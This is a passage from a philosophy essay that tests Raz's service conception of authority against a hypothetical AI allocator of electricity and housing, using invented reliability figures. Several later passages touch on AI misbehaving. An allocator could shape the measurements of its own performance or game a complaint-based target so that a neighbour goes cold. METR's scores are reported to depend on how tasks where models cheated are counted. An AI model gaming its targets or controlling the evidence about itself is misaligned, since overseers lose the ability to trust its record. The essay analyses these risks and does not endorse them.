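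The totals in the table don't answer Gur's objection, because they count all mistakes equally. If obeying on one evening would endanger Ruth's sister, a few extra dinners at the right time would not make up for it. So Gur seems right that preemption cannot be absolute. He defends a middle course, on which a reasonably just legal system gives people reasons to adopt a law-abiding attitude, which disposes them to obey without making disobedience impossible. He doesn't think people should simply weigh each directive against their other reasons. Drawing on psychological research, he argues that people judge their own cases badly because they favour themselves, discount the future too steeply and fail to notice their own biases. Such biases might make Ruth think she was right 95% of the time when she was right only 85%.

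### A habit that people can interrupt

Quigley also proposes a middle course, based on habit. A habit in this sense is a trainable disposition that works automatically until something unusual interrupts it. Commuters don't normally deliberate about their route, but they do if they see the road is closed. Someone with a habit of obeying the law would ordinarily follow it without deliberating, but if something seemed suspicious, she would stop and consider all the reasons, with none excluded.

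The main case for this view is an example about a pandemic. A government divides its territory into districts and restricts travel between them, and waivers take time. Someone who lives near a boundary has a seriously ill loved one a few streets away on the other side who cannot get proper care. She is no expert on epidemics, and the policy is not a mistake, but it seems that she should cross the boundary and help. Quigley calls this "accidental expertise", meaning that she happens to have information about her own situation that bears on how the rule applies. Raz's exemption for the expert pharmacologist covers a whole domain, but nobody could have specified an exemption for her case in advance. It is also not always obvious in such cases that the rule should give way. If helping meant a long drive with several stops, she should think about it rather than automatically obey or instinctively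 defy the rule.

With this habit, Ruth relies on her own judgment on the evenings that strike her as unusual. If she is right 95% of the time on those evenings, she gets 91 right overall, against 90 if she always obeys. If she is right only 85% of the time on them, she does worse than if she always obeys. Whether the habit is better than exclusion therefore depends on how well her sense that an evening is unusual picks out the ones when she is more accurate than the allocator.

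As a safeguard, Quigley suggests that people should disobey only when they are confident enough, with a credence of "say, above 0.75". The figure is only an illustration, and Quigley says that the right threshold would vary with the stakes and the person. But the threshold is hard to set. If it refers to Ruth's confidence before she takes the allocator's contrary view into account, 75% is far too low, because someone who is right 75% of the time will be right in only a quarter of her disagreements with a source that is right 90% of the time. If it refers to her confidence afterwards, 75% may be too high. Even on the evenings when she is right 95% of the time, she is right in only 68% of her disagreements with the allocator, so the threshold would stop her from overriding it and she would lose the extra evening.

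Raz's defenders may say that Ruth's biases will also affect her judgment of when to make an exception. Quigley replies that any bias strong enough to do this would also corrupt her judgment about where she is an expert, which Raz needs her to make well. This reply has some force, but Ruth makes the two judgments under different conditions. She can decide whether she is generally better than the allocator on some matter on a quiet afternoon, with a record of past evenings in front of her, but she has to judge a particular order at seven in the evening, when she is hungry.

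In another of Quigley's examples, a worker may leave early when her tasks are finished, but it would look bad if she did so often, and deciding each day would take too much thought. She therefore makes a rule not to consider it. One day, while discussing the rule with colleagues over lunch, she realises that this is an ideal day to leave early. If she treats the rule as exclusionary, she must stay, even though she has already done the thinking that the rule was supposed to save her. Quigley finds this bizarre, and it is, because the rule was there to save effort. But if Ruth follows the allocator because it is more reliable than she is, having already thought about tonight's order doesn't license her to act on her conclusion, which is still right only 70% of the time.

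Quigley's argument relies partly on the fact that laws must be fairly simple for people to use them, and so cannot fit every case. The allocator, by contrast, could set a separate limit for each household and revise it within seconds if Ruth reported the oxygen concentrator. Reporting it would often be better than obeying in silence or disobeying. This would not help if the allocator did not act on her report, and if it accepted every report, people might start making false ones. The government in Quigley's example makes waivers hard to get for a similar reason.

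### Whether weighing could do the same work

Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that people never need exclusionary reasons, because weighing ordinary reasons is always enough. In one of Raz's examples, Ann has until midnight to accept a complicated investment. She is exhausted and upset, and she turns it down because she cannot trust her judgment that night, not because she thinks the reasons against it are stronger. Raz takes this to be a reason not to act on the merits. Himma answers that considering the offer is itself an act, and that Ann's tiredness gives her ordinary reasons not to do it. She can weigh those reasons and reach the same decision. Likewise, a soldier can treat an order as a very weighty reason that others outweigh only in exceptional cases, such as gross injustice. In Himma's view, Raz's examples show at most that people can coherently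 reason with exclusionary reasons, not that they ever have to.

The figures partly support Himma. If Ruth gave each opinion the weight its record deserved, she would side with the allocator in every ordinary disagreement and do the right thing on 90 evenings, the same number as if she excluded her own view. She would follow her own view on the evenings when she was right 95% of the time, which would raise the total to 91. If she was right only 85% of the time on those evenings and knew it, she would follow the allocator and still do the right thing on 90. As long as yes and no are equally likely to be correct and neither party errs more often in one direction, accurate weighing never does worse than exclusion. Exclusion does better only when people give their own opinions too much weight.

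Raz can reply that people's judgment is often unreliable. Himma could answer that people can count their own unreliability as a reason not to trust their conclusions. But if Ruth then decides not to act on her own view of the merits, she has something very like an exclusionary reason.

One practical difference remains between an order that excludes reasons and one that merely outweighs them. Suppose Ruth is hungry, her sister is visiting and the fish in the fridge will not keep until tomorrow. If the order merely outweighs such reasons, enough of them together could outweigh it. But if the allocator has already considered them, weighing them again reopens a question it has settled and in effect counts them twice. Raz's account, on which the order excludes these reasons, seems better here, though only for reasons the allocator has actually considered.

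Rocchè describes another defence of the preemption thesis, now called the motivational account, citing N. P. Adams's *In Defense of Exclusionary Reasons* (2021). On this account, an exclusionary reason is a reason not to be *motivated* by certain considerations. Those considerations keep their force, so the thesis does not require people to pretend that good reasons are worthless. By contrast, when a friend releases someone from a promise, the reason to keep it disappears. If the allocator's order is mistaken, Ruth's missed dinner is a real loss. It gives the allocator reason to correct its limits and gives Ruth reason to complain, but she should not act on it that evening.

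The account also fits a mixed reaction that Raz thinks is familiar. When a soldier rightly disobeys an unjust but legitimate order, people may feel that he deserves both a medal and a court martial. This is weak evidence because, as Michael Moore pointed out, people are torn in the same way when ordinary reasons conflict.

The motivational account leaves it unclear how people should avoid acting on the excluded reasons. Rocchè asks whether they must consciously set these reasons aside or may use any method that works. Andrej Vassiliou, in a reply to Gur, treats exclusion as part of a theory of what reasons people have, which he distinguishes from a method of making decisions. If that is right, a habit of obedience could be a way of respecting exclusionary reasons rather than an alternative to them. Quigley and Raz would still disagree about suspicious cases, in which the habit stops operating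 and the excluded reasons influence the decision again.

### Whether advice would do as well

If the allocator only advised Ruth each evening whether to use the oven, and she always took its advice, she would still do the right thing on the same 90 evenings. In a passage quoted in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014), Raz says that people benefit from expert advice only if they let it preempt their own assessment of the evidence. The allocator's accuracy may therefore be a good reason to follow it consistently, but it does not explain why the allocator should issue orders.

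Orders can add assurance that other people will comply. Suppose the three households share a strict limit of 100 units, the allocator's figures for them add up to exactly 100, and no household draws less than its figure. If Daniel and Leila treat the figures as advice, and each independently keeps to them on 90% of evenings, both will do so on only 81%. On the other 19%, the power will fail whatever Ruth does. If they treat the figures as binding and each keeps to them on 99% of evenings, both will do so on about 98%. Ruth's restraint will then prevent a power failure more often, even though the figures are no more accurate.

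However, the assurance comes from what the neighbours do, so advice that everyone habitually follows would also provide it. Quigley argues that habit and fear of punishment are enough to keep people coordinated, and that coordinating people is not enough for authority, since a tyranny can do so through harsh punishment.

Still, accurate advice can fail to coordinate households, since it might only state a range of fair figures. An order sets one figure for each household and makes clear that no household may revise its figure alone. This advantage doesn't settle whether households have a duty to obey. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, agrees with Raz that authoritative directives preempt other reasons, but denies that better conformity to reason explains why they do.

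### Deferring to AI in belief

Philosophers have begun to ask a similar question about belief. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argued that people should sometimes let an authority's belief replace their own reasons for believing something. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers extending this view to AI systems that are more reliable than their users. Under this extension, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, someone who recognises such a system as an authority on a subject should let its output replace her own reasons for and against a belief. The argument is again about track records, since mixing in a less reliable party's judgment tends to make the result less accurate.

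Lange rejects AI preemptionism, arguing that familiar objections to deferring to human experts apply with more force to machines. First, an authority may not know everything its users know. Because an AI system is usually right and its reasoning is hard to inspect, users may wrongly assume that it has already considered their information. Ruth, for instance, might assume that the allocator knows about her sister's oxygen concentrator. Second, people can end up deferring to a bad authority without a way to correct the mistake. A human expert may reveal that she is unreliable by hesitating or contradicting herself, but an AI system may show no such signs, and it may also influence what other information its users see. Lange also worries that a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons at all.

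Lange instead proposes a total evidence view, on which people add the system's output to their other evidence. By default they should still defer to a system with a well-established advantage. They should withhold or reconsider their deference if the question is outside the domain where the system has proved itself, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if they have evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange argues that this also keeps people from losing their own expertise, but admits that it is demanding in practice.

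The last of these exceptions resembles Quigley's accidental expertise, and it carries the same risk that people will overestimate what they know. The exception for conflicting sources is easier to defend. Suppose Ruth can consult a second system that is also right 90% of the time, and that all three parties' errors are independent. Out of 100 evenings, the two systems will both be right on 81 and disagree on 18. When they disagree, neither deserves more trust, and Ruth's own opinion is still right 70% of the time. If she uses it to break the tie, she gets the right answer on 81 + 12.6 = 93.6 evenings, compared with 90 if she lets the allocator replace her own judgment completely.

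Even if the preemptionists are right about belief, it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to obey. Suppose Ruth should believe, on the allocator's word, that her fair share tonight is 35 units. If she also has a duty to take no more than her fair share, she should take no more than 35. But this duty depends on what her fair share actually is, and the allocator's word is only evidence of that. If an engineer then proves to her that the correct figure is 40, she no longer has any reason to believe that it is 35, and no duty to stop there. A binding order would be different. Raz says that people should conform to a legitimate authority's directives even when those directives are mistaken. Unless the mistake was of a kind that put the order beyond the allocator's power, Ruth might still have to stop at 35, even though she knows that her fair share is 40.

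McMyler gives a further reason to doubt the parallel. In Raz's account, a preemptive reason is a reason not to *act* for certain other reasons, and a person can decide whether to act for a given reason. McMyler doubts that a person can decide in the same way whether to believe something for a given reason. Evidence about the power supply can settle whether power is short tonight, but there is no further question of that kind about which grounds to believe it on, so nothing could count as evidence for an answer. McMyler tentatively concludes that there are no preemptive reasons for belief in Raz's sense, although Raz thought there were. If so, defenders of AI preemptionism need another account of how a system's output replaces a user's own reasons.

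McMyler also points out that people can let a device determine what they do without obeying it. A driver may sensibly take whichever exit her GPS indicates and disregard her own sense of direction. If she takes a different exit, she may get lost, but she hasn't disobeyed anyone.

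## Whether people could know that the allocator is more reliable

The calculations about Ruth's evenings assumed that the allocator is right 90% of the time and that she knows this. In practice she would see only a series of limits and some of their effects. This affects whether the allocator has authority over her. Raz wrote in 2006 that a body can be an authority only if its subjects can know that it meets the normal justification thesis and the independence condition. Under this requirement, the knowability condition, an allocator whose superiority nobody could discover would have no authority over anyone, however good its limits were.

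### Why an authority has to be knowable

Kirby quotes Raz's argument for the condition, which is that people can reliably follow an authority's directives only if they have reliable beliefs about who has authority and what they have directed. Someone without such beliefs may obey the right authority, but only by luck.

Suppose ten systems send Ruth limits every evening, and she cannot tell them apart. One is right 90% of the time and the other nine are right 50% of the time. Her own judgment is right 70% of the time, so she would gain by following the good system. But if she picks one at random, she can expect to be right only 54% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54). The normal justification thesis alone would not rule out the good system's authority, because it concerns only how well she would do if she followed that particular system. Yet it would be odd to say she has a duty to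 obey it when trying to do so would make her conduct worse.

The condition can hold even if Ruth has not investigated anything. In Raz's view, something is knowable if an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter would reveal it. For the use of an oven, a quick look at published records has to be enough. If only months of study would show that the allocator does better with ovens, that fact is not knowable in the relevant sense. Months of study might be reasonable before a city lets a system decide who gives up a hospital bed, so the allocator could have authority over beds even if its reliability took that long to establish.

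### Kirby's question about belief

A fact can be knowable without anyone believing it. Kirby asks whether Raz also requires people to *believe* that the authority meets Raz's conditions, at least in the sense that they would agree if asked. Suppose Ruth's neighbour Daniel has never looked at the allocator's record and thinks the scheme is a swindle. If belief is necessary, the allocator's orders do not bind him.

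Some of what Raz wrote supports the requirement. He says that people who follow an authority remain self-reliant, because their own judgment leads them to recognise it. In *Legitimate Authority* (1979) he made the stronger claim that reason never justifies giving up one's right and duty to act on one's own judgment of what ought to be done, all things considered. If Daniel judges that he should ignore the allocator but is still bound by it, it is hard to see how he could be acting on his own judgment.

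Other passages count against the belief requirement. In *Disagreement in Politics* (1998), Raz says that Nazis and religious extremists who reject the government on principle are "the people we need a government to control". In another essay, he describes governments as telling their subjects that the laws bind them whether or not they agree. Kirby concludes that Raz has to choose whether to keep the requirement. If he keeps it, he can say that authority respects self-reliance, but a government that acts on contested views about the good has no authority over people who sincerely reject those views. If he drops it, the government may have that authority, but some of its subjects will have to act against their own judgment.

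One compromise is to require only that people *could* find out. This fits the word "knowable". In 1998 Raz also said that justifications are in principle available to the public, and that people may rely partly on testimony to understand them. Kirby replies that long inquiry into abortion, animal rights and religion has only deepened disagreement. A government acting on true but disputed views about such matters would still fail this requirement.

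Raz also appeals to what people of "normal capacities" could understand, which Kirby finds ambiguous. The phrase could refer to average people, but they may be wrong, and it is unclear why their mistakes should limit anyone's authority. It could instead refer to whoever would recognise the truth, but then the condition excludes nothing. Kirby imagines that the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick was right about politics and that John Rawls studied his theory at length without being persuaded. Saying that Rawls could have known "in principle" that Nozick was right seems to mean only that he would have known it if he had been someone else, and Kirby notes that a dog could also meet that standard.

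Kirby also considers a reading on which a government has authority only over people who recognise it but may still coerce the rest. In the city, officials could then cut Daniel's supply at the meter without claiming that he had a duty to keep to his limit. But this reading also has the awkward implication that the state could restrain a criminal who sincerely rejected its authority but could not punish her for breaking a law, since the law never bound her.

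The compromise seems the best reading for cases like the allocator's, though it does not support everything Raz says about government. Daniel could find out whether the allocator's limits have prevented blackouts, and if he refuses to look, his ignorance is a poor excuse for exceeding them. But he and Ruth might spend years considering whether a family's need outweighs her thirty years in her home and still disagree. So the compromise makes the allocator's authority over electricity easier to establish than its authority over housing.

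### Placani's three objections

In *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) doubts that people could meet the knowability condition even with good evidence about how a body performs. Placani's first objection relies on a distinction between belief and acceptance that Raz also uses. People accept a claim when they act on the assumption that it is true because they believe there is sufficient reason to do so. Placani cites an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which someone believes that a very tall ladder is stable but does not accept this until she has checked, because so much depends on it. People can also accept what they do not believe, as scientists do when they work with a theory they doubt.

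According to Placani, the normal justification thesis supports only acceptance. It shows that Ruth would do better by treating the allocator's orders as binding. This gives her a reason to act as if the allocator were legitimate, but she has to be able to know that it is legitimate, and the thesis provides no evidence of that.

The best reply is that this depends on what legitimacy is. A drug is effective if patients do better by taking it, so a trial that shows they do is evidence that the drug works, as well as a reason to take it. If legitimacy consists in meeting Raz's conditions, then evidence that the allocator meets them is evidence that it is legitimate. Placani can answer that Raz did not think the two conditions were always sufficient. People will also reject the comparison with the drug if they doubt that the benefits of treating an order as binding can make it binding. Both objections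 are about what legitimacy is, so Ruth could not settle them by learning more about the allocator.

Placani's second objection concerns the independence condition, which requires Ruth to compare the value of getting things right with the value of deciding for herself. These values may be incommensurable, and Raz admits that it is then "undetermined" whether someone is subject to authority. Placani infers that people will sometimes be unable to know whether the condition holds. Raz could reply that in such cases there is no fact for Ruth to know, and the allocator's authority has not been established. The objection would be fatal only if all cases were like this, but few people care deeply about choosing their own kilowatt limit. It has more force for decisions about homes and medical treatment.

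The third objection is that Raz says too little about what "right reason" is. To test an authority, people need some idea of what it is supposed to help them do, and their ideas differ with their values and traditions. They also may not know which reasons the authority considered in issuing a directive or how much weight it gave each. Placani adds, citing Margaret Martin, that Raz seems to tell people both to keep assessing whether an authority improves their conduct and to set aside the reasons they would need to assess this.

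Ruth can partly check whether the allocator is more reliable. She may still think about the reasons an order excludes, so she can obey tonight and review the allocator's record on Sunday. She can also recognise some successes and failures without a theory of right reason. Placani describes a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who has no view about the toys can still see whether boats collide and whether the club runs well. Similarly, Ruth can see that a neighbour's heating stayed on. But nearly everyone agrees about such cases. Where people disagree about what counts as success, they have no agreed results to check, so Placani's objection still applies.

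### What Ruth could find out

If success is clear enough to recognise, Ruth could learn a good deal about the allocator's reliability from its results, even if it calculates far faster than she does and uses data she could never read.

A record of past decisions is the simplest evidence. In the earlier figures, Ruth and the allocator disagree on 34 evenings out of 100, and the allocator is right on 27 of those 34. If the two were equally good, a split at least that favourable to the allocator would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such trials. So a few months of records could show that the allocator is better on average, provided that someone can establish afterwards what the right answer was each evening.

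Rare disasters are harder to rule out. An allocator that has run for 1,000 evenings without one could still have a risk of about 3 in 1,000 per evening, since a system with that risk would get through 1,000 evenings without a disaster about 5% of the time. That risk would mean roughly one disaster a year. Records also go out of date. If engineers replace the model behind the allocator, the existing record is evidence about the old system, and Ruth needs some reason to think that the new one behaves similarly.

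Ruth can also check individual results she could not have produced herself. A timetable for every operating theatre in the city may be very hard to construct, but it is easy to verify that no surgeon is in two places at once. Similarly, she can add up three limits and confirm that they come to no more than 100 units. It is harder for her to verify that a timetable is the best one, or that its order of patients is fair. The allocator might also do well on cases simple enough to check and badly on the rest, so she needs some evidence that the two kinds of case are alike.

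Ruth might instead rely on an independent audit. Raz's remarks about testimony allow this, and it is how most people know that a bridge is safe. The auditors need not be able to do the allocator's job, but they need information that the allocator has not selected. Suppose the allocator measures unmet need by counting requests for extra power. If residents learn that it usually refuses, they may stop asking, and recorded need will fall even though people are still cold. Auditors who used only the allocator's figures would report an improvement, but they would discover the error if they visited residents at home.

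Ruth could also consult a second system. How much she learns when the two systems agree depends on whether they make the same mistakes. The table gives invented figures for two systems that each choose between two possible answers and are right on 90 evenings out of 100.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 88 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 8 |
| They disagree | 18 | 4 |
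| Chance that they are right when they agree | 98.8% | 91.7% |

If the two systems' errors are independent, their agreement nearly removes Ruth's doubt. If both systems err because of the same data, agreement adds little to the 90% she would get from one system alone, and because they rarely disagree, they look more trustworthy than they are. Ruth therefore needs to know something about how engineers built the systems, or to compare their mistakes on cases with known answers.

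### Whether people would have to be the allocator's equals

In the preprint *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that evidence like this would run out if the gap in ability became large enough. Rost claims that theories of governance, including Raz's, presuppose "cognitive comparability", a rough parity of cognitive architecture between those who govern and those they govern. To test this, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a limited constitutional role, which human institutions can suspend and must periodically reauthorise. Even assuming the system tries to do its job, Rost finds structural failures on four of the six dimensions used to assess it, including legitimacy.

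The claim is plausible for some theories. Rawls held that political power must be justifiable by reasons that citizens can share. Rost distinguishes a system that is merely opaque, because people lack the tools to inspect it, from one whose reasoning no human could follow even with full access. The second kind would have trouble meeting Rawls's demand. But Rost recognises that Raz's account is different, and says it requires people to assess an authority's record but not to understand its reasoning.

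Rost also says that Raz restricts his account to contexts in which subjects can still "independently evaluate" the authority's performance. But in the passages Kirby and Placani quote, Raz requires only that people be able to form reliable beliefs through an inquiry suited to the matter. He allows them to depend on what others tell them, and says they may come to recognise an authority by reflecting on concrete events without being able to state exactly what convinced them. These passages don't require each subject to evaluate the authority unaided, and they don't mention parity. For example, people who play chess badly can know that a program plays better than any human because they can see who wins.

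One of Rost's own examples counts against the importance of parity. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing the risk that defendants will reoffend, as long as they received warnings about its limitations. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and its workings were hidden only because its developer claimed them as a trade secret. So people may be unable to inspect a system that is much less intelligent than they are. Outsiders could still test its results, and Rost reports research in which it predicted no better than untrained volunteers with minimal information.

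Rost's narrower arguments are stronger. To judge whether following the allocator is an improvement, people have to know what would have happened otherwise. That may be very hard to establish once the allocator has run the grid for twenty years, because the city will have changed around it and nobody will remember how to manage without it. Rost concedes that people routinely evaluate central banks, which also change the conditions under which others judge them. With help from staff economists, legislators can see whether a bank has hit its inflation target. The city could keep a similar basis for comparison by introducing the allocator one district at a time and leaving some districts outside it.

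A more capable system could also shape the measurements of its performance by anticipating how people will make them. The example of refused requests shows how this could happen even without any intention to deceive. Auditors who gather their own data can guard against the simpler forms of this, but their reports would be much weaker evidence of the allocator's reliability if it could also influence them or predict which homes they would visit. The gap in ability matters here because it could let the allocator control the evidence about itself, and the problem would be less serious for an equally capable system without that control.

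Rost's last argument is a regress. People need good measures to evaluate the system, but perhaps only the system can tell whether the measures capture what people value. This seems overstated. Ruth might not be able to foresee how a measure of unmet need will go wrong, but she can tell that it has when she meets a freezing neighbour whose needs it counts as met. She would be in real difficulty only if neither she nor anyone she trusted could recognise any sign of the failures.

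### Accuracy at the wrong task

Targets other than total welfare can also differ from people's own reasons. Suppose engineers train the allocator to set limits that will not provoke complaints, and it succeeds on 97% of evenings. Leila complains whenever her limit falls below 32 units, but Daniel never complains. The allocator learns that it can cut Daniel's limit without cutting Leila's. An audit that compared its predictions with the number of complaints would rate it as excellent even though Daniel was cold.

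The same gap would remain if COMPAS predicted reoffending perfectly, because a judge would still have to decide how heavily to weigh future offences against what each defendant had already done. The Wisconsin court allowed judges to use the tool to inform sentences but not to determine them.

Liver allocation in the United Kingdom shows how the choice of target can affect who benefits. Since 2018 the national scheme for offering livers from deceased donors has used a Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much longer each patient would live over the next five years with the liver than without it. Published modelling suggests that the scheme disadvantages younger patients.

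A simplified example with invented figures shows how an accurate forecast could do this. Suppose a patient of 65 would live for 1 year without a transplant and 12 years with one, while a patient of 30 would live for 2 years without and 40 with. The transplant would give the older patient 11 more years and the younger one 38. But a five-year window counts at most 5 years of survival, so the older patient's benefit is 5 − 1 = 4 years and the younger patient's is 5 − 2 = 3. The older patient therefore ranks first, even though every prediction is correct.

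Someone could defend a short window because forecasts over decades are much less certain, or because people who may die soon have an especially strong claim. A critic could reply that the window ignores most of what a young patient stands to lose. More accurate five-year predictions would not resolve this disagreement, which is about what the scheme should achieve.

Raz's test therefore requires two kinds of evidence. The first is about how often the allocator hits its target, which auditors can measure. The second is about whether hitting the target helps the people the allocator directs conform better to their own reasons. Establishing this takes moral argument about what those reasons are, as well as facts about the people's lives. A hospital with only the first kind of evidence could trust the allocator's forecasts but would have no grounds to treat its rankings as binding.

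### How well anyone can measure this now

Even the first kind of evidence is hard to get for the most capable systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Whether such an attempt counts as a success depends on what the tester wanted the task to show, so the choice of target affects the measurement here too.

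A time horizon also doesn't measure whether people would act better on their own reasons by deferring to the model, which is Raz's question. A model that succeeds half the time on long tasks might be very useful to an engineer who can discard its failures, but a patient who has already given up a hospital bed because of a bad order cannot discard the order.

A study closer to Raz's test would compare people in three groups, with streets assigned to each at random. One group would treat the allocator's limits as binding, one would receive the same figures as advice, and one would carry on as usual. Researchers could record blackouts, wasted power and homes without heat, and choose several standards of fairness in advance. The first group's results would include everyone who tried to keep to the limits, even those who sometimes failed. The researchers would also report results separately for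 people with unusual needs.

If the second group did as well as the first, the city would have evidence that the allocator's figures were useful, but no evidence that they had to be issued as orders. Neither the tests of COMPAS's accuracy nor METR's time horizons include this comparison. A city could make it for electricity within a winter or two. For housing, researchers could follow Ruth and the family of five for years and record their health, their friendships and how often Ruth saw her sister, but these findings would not settle whether Ruth had a reason to leave.

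## Whether an AI can issue directives, and whose authority they would carry

However reliable the allocator is, it might not be the kind of thing that can issue directives, just as a very reliable barometer is not. Raz's *Authority, Law, and Morality* (1985) sets out two conditions that anything must meet to be capable of having authority, whether or not its authority would be justified. First, a directive must be, or at least be presented as, someone's view of how its subjects ought to behave. Second, the subjects must be able to identify the directive without relying on the reasons it is meant to settle.

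In *Must the Law Be Capable of Possessing Authority?*, Smith (2012) traces the view requirement to the dependence thesis. A directive could not be based on Ruth's own reasons if nobody even presented it as a view about what she should do. The identification requirement follows from the preemption thesis, because an order cannot replace Ruth's weighing of reasons if she has to do that weighing to find out what the order is. Smith adds that Ruth must be able to identify both that an order exists and what it requires.

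### Finding out what the order is

An order to draw no more than 35 units this evening easily meets the identification requirement, because Ruth can read the number without knowing how the allocator arrived at it. This holds even if no human could follow the allocator's reasoning, though such opacity makes it hard to check whether the order is a good one. Ruth also has to be able to tell a real order from a forgery, and a public register could let her do that.

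If the allocator told Ruth to take no more than her fair share, it would not meet the requirement in any useful way. As Smith explains Raz's view, people can find out that someone thinks they should act morally without doing any moral reasoning, but they need moral reasoning to find out what acting morally requires. Ruth would know the allocator's view but still have to work out her share herself.

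Vague orders cause a subtler problem. Suppose the allocator orders Ruth to vacate "the flat", and she also has a storage room in the basement. If an official had written the order, she could ask whether he meant to include the storage room. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić 2026) reports that Raz thought people who interpret deliberately made law must look for its makers' intention. If the allocator has no intentions, Ruth might instead ask what the order is for. But then she has to weigh the family's need for a storage room against her own, and the order was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

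Published definitions or a further message from the allocator would help. Rabanos and Spaić also think that readers can give a text a definite meaning without an author's intention, as judges do when they choose among its possible meanings. That is probably true, but a judge who chooses on the merits has made part of the decision herself.

### A view or a calculation

It is harder to say whether the allocator's output counts as a view. Suppose a very simple program divides 100 units among the three households, which want 50, 40 and 40. Its designers have set it to minimize the sum of the squared shortfalls. That sum is smallest when the cuts are equal, so the program prints 40, 30 and 30. If the designers had set it to minimize the largest percentage cut, it would have divided the supply in proportion to demand and printed about 38.5 for Ruth instead of 40.

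Each result is a correct answer to a mathematical problem. It implies that Ruth ought to stop at 40, or at 38.5, only if we add the premise that she ought to keep to the solution. Nothing in the program corresponds to this premise. If anyone accepts it, the designers or the council that hired them do, so any view about what Ruth should do is theirs.

However, an output can be both a calculated result and a view. A benefits officer who uses a formula to work out a payment may also believe that the claimant ought to get it, and she would reconsider if she learned that the formula had ignored a disabled child. The simple program would keep printing 40 after Ruth's sister arrived with her oxygen concentrator, unless someone changed its inputs or its goal. A more sophisticated allocator might take account of Ruth's report, revise her limit, explain the change and keep its later orders consistent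 with it.

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind identify mental states by the role they play, whatever they are made of. They could say that a machine has a view if it has an internal state that plays the same role as the officer's belief. If the point of requiring a view is that directives must be based on their subjects' reasons, this seems enough for Raz's purpose, since such an allocator would register Ruth's reasons and adjust its orders to them. If Hershovitz is right that only the content of directives matters, it is unclear why the allocator needs a view at all.

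### The case for requiring intention

One reason to require more is that guidance can be good without being an order, as the driver with the GPS illustrates. On Owens's account, a command communicates an intention to put someone under an obligation, and an allocator could track Ruth's reasons perfectly without having that intention.

Rabanos and Spaić report that Raz thought a lawmaker makes law only by an act that expresses her intention to make that law, or to make a particular text count as law. Himma adds that whoever issues an authoritative telling must have the power to impose their will on its subjects, and must act under a claim of right that rests on a system the subjects accept or acquiesce in. But Himma derives these requirements from how people use the word "authority" and from the assumptions they share when they apply it to hard cases. Both the usage and the assumptions formed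 when only people gave orders, so they are weak evidence about what a machine could do.

Rabanos and Spaić argue that law, at least, does not require intention. They distinguish the intentions to make some law or other, to make a text with particular content, and to make people behave in a certain way, and they think language models have none of these. Their evidence about the models dates from 2023 and 2024, and they rightly give little weight to ChatGPT's statement that it has no intentions. But their main argument would hold even if the models did have intentions. It draws on the legal philosopher Karl Olivecrona, who held that commands involve a personal relationship between two people, whereas a law influences conduct because it has gone through a certain procedure and carries the label "law".

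Rabanos and Spaić end with the example of a tribe that finds a book of rules, adopts it at a meeting and begins to live by it. One member then discovers that cats jumping on typewriters produced the text, and that their keeper saved whatever made sense. He announces that the tribe has no law. Rabanos and Spaić think he is wrong, because the tribe uses the book as law.

The example is persuasive about law, but it doesn't show that the cats had authority over the tribe. Nobody based the rules on the tribe's reasons, so if the rules suited the tribe, it was by luck. If the book binds anyone, it's presumably because the tribe decided to live by it, and that decision did express a view about how its members should behave.

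So a text might count as law even if its source could not have authority. Raz thought that law itself must be capable of having authority. *Raz's appeal to law's authority* (Martin 2023) reconstructs his argument as follows. A legal system could not have de facto authority unless officials or subjects sincerely took it to be legitimate, which they could not do unless it was capable of having authority. Martin objects that people make sincere mistakes about concepts. Someone may sincerely claim that a spider is an insect because it is a small invertebrate, but no spider can be an insect. Smith similarly argues that officials who claim authority for the law may be confused about what authority requires.

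These objections seem right, and they also apply to the allocator. If its messages begin "You are hereby required" and the whole city believes them, this belief does not show that the allocator is even capable of legitimate authority. The objections also do not make Raz's requirements easier to meet, since Smith and Martin dispute only whether law must be able to meet them.

### Authority in the machine itself

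If the allocator's orders bind Ruth, the authority behind them could belong to the allocator, to the people who run it, or to an institution that adopts its outputs. The service argument requires different evidence in each case.

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, suggests as a rough test that a system very likely holds power itself if it can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise and is not under another agent's effective control. The simple program that prints 40 is only a tool, and the people who set it up hold the power. An allocator that learned its own rules and changed limits too fast for anyone to supervise might hold power itself. Lazar says it would not need to be conscious or a moral agent to do so.

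Having power does not give the allocator authority. If it had authority too, the service argument would take its simplest form, a direct comparison of Ruth's record with the allocator's. That argument would depend on whether the allocator could have a view, or an intention, of the right kind. Darwall would also ask whether it had the standing to make demands of Ruth. If engineers replaced the model, the new one would not inherit the old one's authority merely by running on the same machines.

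### Authority in the people who run it

Engineers and managers can have views about what Ruth should do. But if the authority is theirs, the allocator's accuracy matters less than the goals they choose for it. Suppose the company that runs the simple program decides to count Daniel's squared shortfall twice because he is elderly. The program then cuts his supply by 6 units and the others' by 12 each, so it prints 38 for Ruth, 34 for Daniel and 28 for Leila. It has solved the new problem as accurately as the old one. To establish the company's authority, someone would have to show that Ruth does better by following the company's judgment about how much an elderly neighbour's needs should count. Skill at building software is not evidence of that.

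Lazar describes a real decision of this kind from the COVID-19 pandemic, when contact-tracing apps could work properly only with a Bluetooth protocol from Google and Apple. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar argues that even if the companies weighed privacy against public health correctly, the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

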